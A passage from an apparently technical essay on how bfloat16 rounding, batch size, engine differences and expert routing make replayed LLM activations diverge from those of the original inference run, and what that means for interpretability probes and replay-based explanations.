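| Attention scores and attention weights | Out of reach | Out of reach |

"Identical" here means equal in every bit. The last row is out of reach because vLLM uses fused attention.

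The difference for queries and keys arises because capturing them prevents the compiler from fusing some steps. Fused steps can pass 32-bit values to each other, but a capture point between them forces the tensor into main memory in the model's storage format. If that format is bfloat16, the next step uses rounded values, but 32-bit storage avoids this rounding. Qwen3 normalises and rotates its queries and keys before attention, which probably gives the compiler more steps to fuse there than elsewhere.

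This complicates recomputing attention weights from captured queries and keys. The table covers one small model, so the comparison is worth repeating for any other model before trusting a capture point.

### How far the activations move

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how batch size and number format affect Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B, using batches of 4, 8 or 16 texts. In every row of the table, only the batch size changed. The second column gives the length of the difference between two residual-stream vectors as a share of the vector's own length. The last two columns show how often the runs chose different tokens under greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token.

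| Format | Typical change in activations at the prompt | Different first token | Different tokens by token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bfloat16 | 0.5 to 1.3% | 2.1% | 25% |
| FP16 | 0.13 to 0.17% | 0.4% | 3.6% |
| 32-bit | At most 0.00005% | None | None |

FP16 produces about one-eighth as much numerical noise as bfloat16, as expected from its three extra fraction bits. For Gemma, changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the activations slightly more than converting the whole model from 32-bit to bfloat16 did. A researcher who replays a bfloat16 run in 32-bit gets less noisy values, but they differ from the ones the engine computed.

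The noise had no consistent direction, and later layers were typically only 1.6 times noisier than an early one. In bfloat16, though, a text's ten nearest neighbours in activation space differed by about 5% between runs, so methods that group activations by similarity are more vulnerable to this noise than methods that look at broad directions.

Choosing the wrong 16-bit format can also ruin a replay, though this failure is easy to detect. Gemma 3 4B produces activations larger than FP16 can represent, and in Khatri's FP16 runs every recorded vector from the middle of the model onwards was invalid.

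### When the next token changes

A small numerical change can change the output text when two tokens are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the same model was run twice on the same question. One run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picked a different word in each run, so the model computed all later tokens from different preceding text.

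Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Over 90% of its answers to a set of maths problems diverged somewhere in bfloat16, compared with 2.2% in 32-bit precision. Reasoning models write long answers, which gives them many chances to reach a near-tie between candidate tokens.

Outputs from repeated runs of the same prompt can match for many tokens before they differ, and the first difference can seem trivial. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3 235B 1,000 times to describe Richard Feynman, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

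Researchers should save the token IDs from the original run and feed them to the replay instead of generating the answer again. The replay then processes the same tokens, so only numerical drift remains. Saving the IDs is safer than saving the text, because a tokenizer may split the finished text into different tokens than the model produced.

But a replay on the right tokens can still favour a different token from the one the model chose. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3 8B. With greedy decoding, the model wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". When a second engine scored the same text with the same parameters, its top choice after "states" was a colon and a line break, with a probability of 56%. The first engine ranked "that" at least as high as the colon, so it must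 have given the colon at most 50%. Someone using the second engine's activations to explain why the model wrote "that" would be studying a run that favoured the colon.

### Differences between engines

That example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores. Developers usually generate the answers in a serving engine and then compute the probabilities of the same tokens in a training engine. The second step is a replay, so this field has some of the best measurements of how much the results of two engines differ.

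For Qwen3 1.7B, the average log-probability gap between the two engines was small, but the largest gaps were close to 1.0, meaning one engine gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. Gaps can also arise because the serving engine is still using older parameters. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this effect from numerical differences between the engines. It treats the numerical part as roughly constant during training, while the part from outdated parameters grows with each update.

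*QUADS* (2026) compares activations directly and reports that the training engine Megatron-LM and the serving engine SGLang produced different ones when running a 25-billion-parameter model in bfloat16 on identical inputs. The differences were consistently larger in certain entries of the vectors. The largest gap in a token's log-probability was about 0.74, a factor of 2.1 in probability. When SGLang used 4-bit parameters and activations, the largest gap rose to about 1.3, a factor of 3.7. These figures are for the worst tokens in each training step, so typical tokens were much closer.

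The same disturbance matters more for some tokens than for others. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express it as a shift ε in the log-odds of a token. If the replay gives the token probability p and the serving engine gave it q, then

$$\frac{p}{q}=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

If the serving engine's log-odds are 0.5 lower than the replay's, a probability of 0.99 in the replay corresponds to 0.984 in the serving engine, while a probability of 0.5 corresponds to 0.38. The measured difference in log-odds was about equally large at every level of confidence, so a replay is most likely to mislead where the model was undecided.

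Mismatches can also be larger in a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K2 Thinking and many other very large open models use this design. Yu, Zhao and colleagues found small, bounded differences between engines in an ordinary model, as expected from bfloat16 rounding. The mixture-of-experts model they measured had a long tail of much larger differences, mainly because a tiny change can make the router choose a different expert. A replay may then record neurons that were never active in the original run. In reinforcement learning, developers already address this problem by making both engines select the same experts. Doing the same for interpretability would require saving the router's choices during the original run.

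### Do probes survive the move?

A probe trained on activations from one program may have to work on activations from another. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive film reviews or spam messages, each at one batch size and in one format, and tested them under the others. Accuracy on prompts never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

Accuracy can stay the same when changes in individual predictions cancel out, so Khatri also counted how often a probe's prediction for the same example differed between two runs.

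| Where the probe reads | Both runs chose the same tokens | The runs chose different tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Generated token 5 | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| Generated token 10 | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| Generated token 20 | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the last prompt token, where both runs had read the same text, 0.076% of verdicts changed. Most of the instability therefore comes from differences in the text. Verdicts changed in both directions about equally often, so a monitor would gain roughly as many false alarms as missed detections.

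This is encouraging for probes that move between engines, but Khatri varied only batch size and format within one software stack. A second engine adds different kernels and perhaps quantised parameters. It can also introduce bugs, such as reading the residual stream before a normalisation step in one program and after it in the other. Both tasks were also easy. A misuse monitor that may raise only a few false alarms has to distinguish much more similar cases, and Khatri expects such probes to be more sensitive.

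### Averages and single outputs

Rounding noise should mostly cancel in an average over many texts. If each of 10,000 activations has an independent error of 1%, the error in their mean is about 0.01%. A direction that separates true statements from false ones, or an attention head that copies names in thousands of prompts, is unlikely to depend on this noise.

The errors don't cancel if they are biased in one direction. Qiu and Yao's *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes such a case in FlashAttention. For two years, users had reported that a small GPT-2 model trained in bfloat16 with FlashAttention would suddenly collapse after several thousand steps, while the same model trained normally with unfused attention.

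The error arises when several tokens tie for the highest score in one row of attention scores. Each of these tokens then has an exponential of exactly 1, so the kernel adds their value entries unscaled. When those entries are mostly negative, rounding tends to make the total too negative. In one addition, the exact sum was −4.70399 and bfloat16 stored −4.71875, an error of −0.0148. The backward pass uses the head's output as a shortcut for computing a sum over the row, so the bias enters the gradients. It builds up because the errors push the parameters in similar directions at every step.

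Qiu and Yao studied one training failure in GPT-2 and found that training recovered when they computed only the product of exponentials and values in 32 bits. Training still failed when a single block covered the whole text, so processing the matrix in blocks was not the cause. A recording involves no parameter updates through which the error could build up, but averaging more texts would not remove this kind of bias from recorded head outputs.

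The argument for replay is weaker for a single surprising output. Suppose a model gives one alarming answer among a million, and the first unusual word was more probable than the alternative by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A replay may produce the other word. That suggests the model was close to both answers and rounding decided between them, so a search for a deeper reason would probably fail. Running the replay at several batch sizes takes little compute and can test this. But if the replay routes a token to a different expert, or the deployed model was quantised, the original cause may be absent from every replay.

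Researchers who control the engine can prevent the problem in new runs, but not in answers that an ordinary engine has already produced. Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. With them, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts came out identical. In a speed test with Qwen3 8B, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) extends the idea to different numbers of GPUs and reports bitwise identical token probabilities from vLLM on four GPUs and a training engine on one. This result shows that the gap between engines can be eliminated, at least for Qwen3 8B, although *QUADS* calls it irreducible.

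### Comparing the conclusions

The disagreement is about conclusions, so a decisive test has to compare those as well as the numbers. A researcher would first check that recording the residual stream inside the serving engine doesn't change the model's output. They would then serve the model under realistic load and record the residual stream, along with the token IDs, the probabilities of the leading tokens and any router choices. Finally, they would run the same token IDs through the slower replay code at several batch sizes.

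The test also needs a control to distinguish rounding differences from bugs. VeXact, the reference engine from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, matches its training engine bit for bit because the two share model code and fix the order of additions in every sum. If activations recorded from two engines matched this way still differ, the recording code has a bug. It may, for example, be attaching vectors to the wrong tokens.

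The researcher would next run the same analyses on the engine's record and the replays: probe classifications, the most active features, and the effect of patching an activation in each program. Near-ties need a separate count because ordinary tokens would hide them in an average. Mixture-of-experts and quantised models also need separate counts.

Two replays at different batch sizes will occasionally differ, and their rate of disagreement sets the level of noise to expect. Suppose they differ on 0.1% of tokens. If the engine and a replay differ about as often, including at near-ties, the replay is good enough. If the engine and a replay differ on 5% of near-ties while two replays differ on 1%, replays are still suitable for averages, but explaining a single output requires a recording from the engine that produced it.
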